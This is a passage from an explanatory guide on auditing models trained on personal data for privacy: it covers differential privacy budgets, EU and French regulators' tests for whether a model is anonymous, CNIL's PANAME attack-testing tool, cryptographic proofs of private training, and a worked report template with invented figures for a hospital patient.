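The noise clearly stops these attacks, but the team designed them for scores without noise, so a better attack might find more. The nearest-neighbour column also needs caution. At ε = 10, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.97 on similarities between −1 and 1, so the selection would depend mostly on noise. The formula also appears to cover the score of only one public image, but a private image can affect millions of scores, and the guarantee for all of them together would be far weaker than the stated ε.

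Using the average avoids both problems. The program adds noise once, to the average private image, and calculates every public score from that noisy average, so one privacy budget covers the whole collection. With 1,000 private images, the sensitivity is also a thousand times smaller. But an average may represent a varied set of scans poorly, and the study doesn't establish how much accuracy any of the private versions would lose.

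If a hospital selects training images in this way, Alice's scan can shape a model without being in its training set. The hospital could truthfully say that it never trained on patient data. Training on the selected images with DP-SGD wouldn't protect her, because that guarantee covers the public images. To cover Alice, the differentially private procedure has to start with the selection. To measure her scan's effect, an auditor would have to randomise whether it is in the private set and repeat both the selection and the training each time.

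## Reporting a finding to a regulator, a court or the person concerned

Suppose Alice's hospital is in France and has fine-tuned a language model on its patients' notes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to the training. It also applies to the finished model unless the model counts as anonymous, and the authorities expect the hospital to show that the model is anonymous.

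### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out the test at the request of the Irish authority. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's personal data from the model itself or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

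Because the test applies to every person, a low average success rate for an attack isn't enough.

The Opinion mentions differential privacy as an example of a protective technique but sets no value of ε. It treats a passed attack test as evidence of resistance to that attack only. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documents that the protection works, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability.

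The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from July 2026, come much closer to the comparison between P and Q. Suppose somebody draws a conclusion about John Smith from a published result, and nobody can trace how. The EDPB suggests producing the result twice, once from the full dataset and once without his data. If the conclusion follows equally well from both results, it comes from knowledge about the population rather than from his data. The insurer's conclusion about the smoker would pass this test.

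Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one protected unit, such as a patient's notes, can change the probability of any conclusion. A small ε per patient would therefore be a strong argument that no conclusion depends on one patient's notes. But the EDPB uses "record" to mean all the data known to relate to one person, so an ε per note or per text sequence doesn't answer its question. Because training is random, comparing one model trained with Smith's data to one trained without it would not be enough.

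The draft treats membership as a possible disclosure in itself. In its example, a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club reveals that Alex was in the original data, and therefore that Alex belongs to the club. An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person, as long as the attacker can identify that person with enough confidence.

### The French method

The French data protection authority, CNIL, turns the Opinion into a working procedure. The steps in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) are roughly these:

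1. Look for signs that the model may have memorised personal data.
2. In most cases, attack the model, starting with the easiest attacks.
3. If an attack succeeds, either assume that all the training data are equally easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out which data are really at risk.
4. Document the analysis, and check it again as attacks improve.

The warning signs include exact dates of birth, rare patients, duplicated records, a large model trained on little data, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without differential privacy. Using differential privacy removes one of these signs, but CNIL doesn't accept the absence of warning signs as proof that a model is safe, and it gives no threshold for ε.

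One of CNIL's examples closely resembles Alice's case. A hospital fine-tunes a language model on pseudonymised medical reports, and simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in the original training. The hospital can stop testing there, but it must assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. If it continues with harder attacks, it may be able to show that the reports are better protected.

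CNIL also suggests removing rare records before training. A hospital that does this should repeat its tests afterwards, because the experiments on the privacy onion effect showed that deleting the most exposed records can expose others.

A developer whose model isn't anonymous can still build it into a system with output filters and restricted access. The GDPR may then not apply to use of the system, but CNIL requires attack tests in every such case. If somebody later extracts personal data from a model the developer had judged anonymous, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

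### PANAME

Few hospitals could run these attacks with research code. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes a project meant to help. CNIL launched it in June 2025 with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and the privacy research project IPoP. PEReN does most of the programming, IPoP leads the science, ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and CNIL manages the project and its legal side.

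In early 2026 the partners looked for unpaid volunteers to test the software and scheduled an opening workshop for 13 April. Under CNIL's call for volunteers, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), testers could suggest loading their model directly, connecting to it through an internal interface or supplying predictions computed in advance. They were not to base decisions about individuals on the results, which would be a good rule for later users too.

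The partners released the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tried it by then, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The software divides an audit into five steps, from connecting to the model to generating a report. It includes membership tests and attempts to reconstruct training data or infer a person's characteristics. The partners stress that a clean result doesn't rule out leaks.

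A positive result also needs care. An appendix to the call describes unusually high confidence on a person's record as a strong sign that the model trained on that exact record. High confidence on a routine record isn't a strong sign of this, but the appendix also describes proxy models, which correct for the problem as LiRA's reference models do. Anyone who receives a PANAME report should check whether the test used proxy models.

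### Whether the legal definition has changed

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have added parts of that ruling to the definition of personal data. The EDPB opposed the change, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*.

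In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Opinion 28/2024 relies on that definition, which remains in force for now. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking* by the privacy campaign group noyb.

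The ruling does affect how a hospital applies that definition, because the answer depends on who will have the model. If the hospital puts the model online, it must consider what anyone might do with it. If it gives the model to one research institute, it must consider the institute's capabilities and those of anyone who might plausibly get the model from there.

The criteria may also change. The EDPB's draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Once final, they will replace the 2014 guidance that the Opinion relies on (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A report to a regulator should therefore state which version of the criteria it uses.

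### Copies of works and information about people

Copyright courts have a different question to answer, which is whether a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to say yes only if it is straightforward to extract the work from the model. They call that outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current US law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.)

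Courts outside the US have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, which had appeared in its outputs. An English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the works in dispute. US courts had not yet decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

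The privacy question is whether somebody can use the model to single out a person from everyone else. That may be possible even if the model doesn't reproduce a single sentence, as in the earlier example of the addiction clinic, where membership alone is revealing. A model that recites the clinic's published leaflet, on the other hand, may raise a copyright problem but exposes no patient.

The two claims therefore need different evidence. A copyright claimant should report the prompts, the number of attempts and the text the model produced. A patient who relies on a membership test should report its false positive rate and explain what membership would reveal.

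### How an outsider can check a privacy claim

A developer's statement that it trained a model at ε = 2 is hard to check. The most basic evidence is a full list of settings: the unit of privacy, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the sampling probability, the noise multiplier, the number of steps, and the accountant and its version. With these, anyone can recalculate ε. Google's report on VaultGemma left out one of them, the sampling probability.

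Published code lets a reviewer check for mistakes in clipping, sampling or adding noise. But neither the settings nor the code shows that the developer used them to train the model in question. An audit tests the model or its training run, but it can disprove a claim, not confirm it.

A cryptographic proof could connect the code to the model. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the training data, a short code that fixes the data without revealing them.
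2. The developer and an outside verifier each contribute a secret random number. The program uses both to draw the batches and the noise, so the developer can't choose convenient noise and the verifier can't subtract it.
3. The developer produces a *zero-knowledge proof* that every step clipped the gradients, added the noise and updated the model as stated. The proof reveals neither the data nor the model.
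4. The verifier checks the proof and confirms that it ends with the released model.

Shamsabadi and colleagues demonstrated a system of this kind, Confidential-DPproof, in 2024. Training an image classifier for CIFAR-10 with a proof took about 100 hours, so the method would probably be too slow for a large language model. The developer also has to arrange the proof before training, because the developer and the auditor must both contribute to the random numbers.

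Even a perfect proof covers only the data in the commitment. It can't show that each patient number belongs to a different person, or that Alice's notes were not also in the text used to train the original model.

### A report about Alice

The table is a report template filled in with invented figures. The hospital has fine-tuned a model and published one treatment-effect estimate with its variance. It has also trained two more models with different random seeds to check whether Alice's influence score is stable.

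| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use of the records | The training log lists all 23 of Alice's notes |
| Unit of privacy | One patient, with all notes under that patient's number |
| Neighbouring datasets | All of one patient's notes replaced with another patient's |
| Releases | Deployed model, μ = 0.6; two further models, μ = 0.6 each; treatment effect, μ = 0.48; its variance, μ = 0.36 |
| Total budget | μ = 1.2, which implies ε = 6.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
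| What the budget allows | At 1% false positives, a test detects a patient at most 13% of the time; one patient shifts an average between 0 and 1 by at most 0.45 |
| Stages not covered | Training of the original model on web text; trials on the same notes to choose the learning rate; mentions of Alice in relatives' notes |
| Evidence for the budget | Settings, code and accountant version attached; outside code review; no cryptographic proof |
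| Membership test | Notes of 1,000 fictitious patients, a random 500 of them included in training; flagging threshold fixed beforehand |
| Error rates | Test flagged 35 of the 500 included (7%) and 25 of the 500 left out (5%) |
| Attribution method | TracIn, computed from private checkpoints on 200 public test cases |
| Stability | Alice's scores in three runs: 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03; 90% of the fictitious patients left out scored between −0.04 and 0.05 |

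The composition rule gives a total of 1.2, the square root of 3 × 0.6² + 0.48² + 0.36². Without the two extra models it would be 0.85, so checking the stability of one influence score used a good deal of everybody's privacy budget. The hospital has to count those models because Alice's scores depend on them.

The total of 1.2 leaves out the learning-rate trials, which used patients' notes and affected the final model, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. A regulator could reasonably ask the hospital to count the trials or to repeat them on public text.

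The membership test's 7% detection rate at 5% false positives is consistent with the claimed budget, which would allow a rate of up to 15% for the deployed model. The gap between 7% and 5% could easily be chance. Alice's influence scores fall within the range for notes that the model never trained on. The hospital can therefore tell her that it used her notes but has no evidence about what they changed, if anything.

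Her scores should appear only in her own copy of the report, because they come from her notes without added noise. The results for the fictitious patients can go to anyone. They come from invented notes and a differentially private model, so publishing them uses no more of the privacy budget.

### Choosing the words

The EDPB's draft guidelines tell organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Other common phrases also overstate findings. The table pairs three of them with sentences the evidence could support.

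| Overstatement | Justified sentence |
|---|---|
| To Alice: "The model does not contain your data." | "We trained the model on your notes. If our stated budget is correct, a test that wrongly flags 1% of people would detect your notes at most 13% of the time." |
| To a regulator: "The audit proves that the model is private." | "Our test flagged 7% of the fictitious patients used in training and 5% of the others. A stronger test might detect more." |
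| To a court: "The test proves that the company trained on my post." | "If the company had not trained on the marked post, the mark would rank this high at most 0.4% of the time." |

The first overstatement is misleading because "contain" has no agreed meaning. The hospital may mean that nobody can make the model reproduce a note, while Alice may take it to mean that the hospital never used her notes.

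The third pair refers to the random string that Alice hid in her blog post. The probability that the company trained on her post also depends on other evidence, such as whether the company collected text from that website, so the 0.4% does not mean that this probability is 99.6%. The justified sentence also assumes that nobody copied the string to another page.
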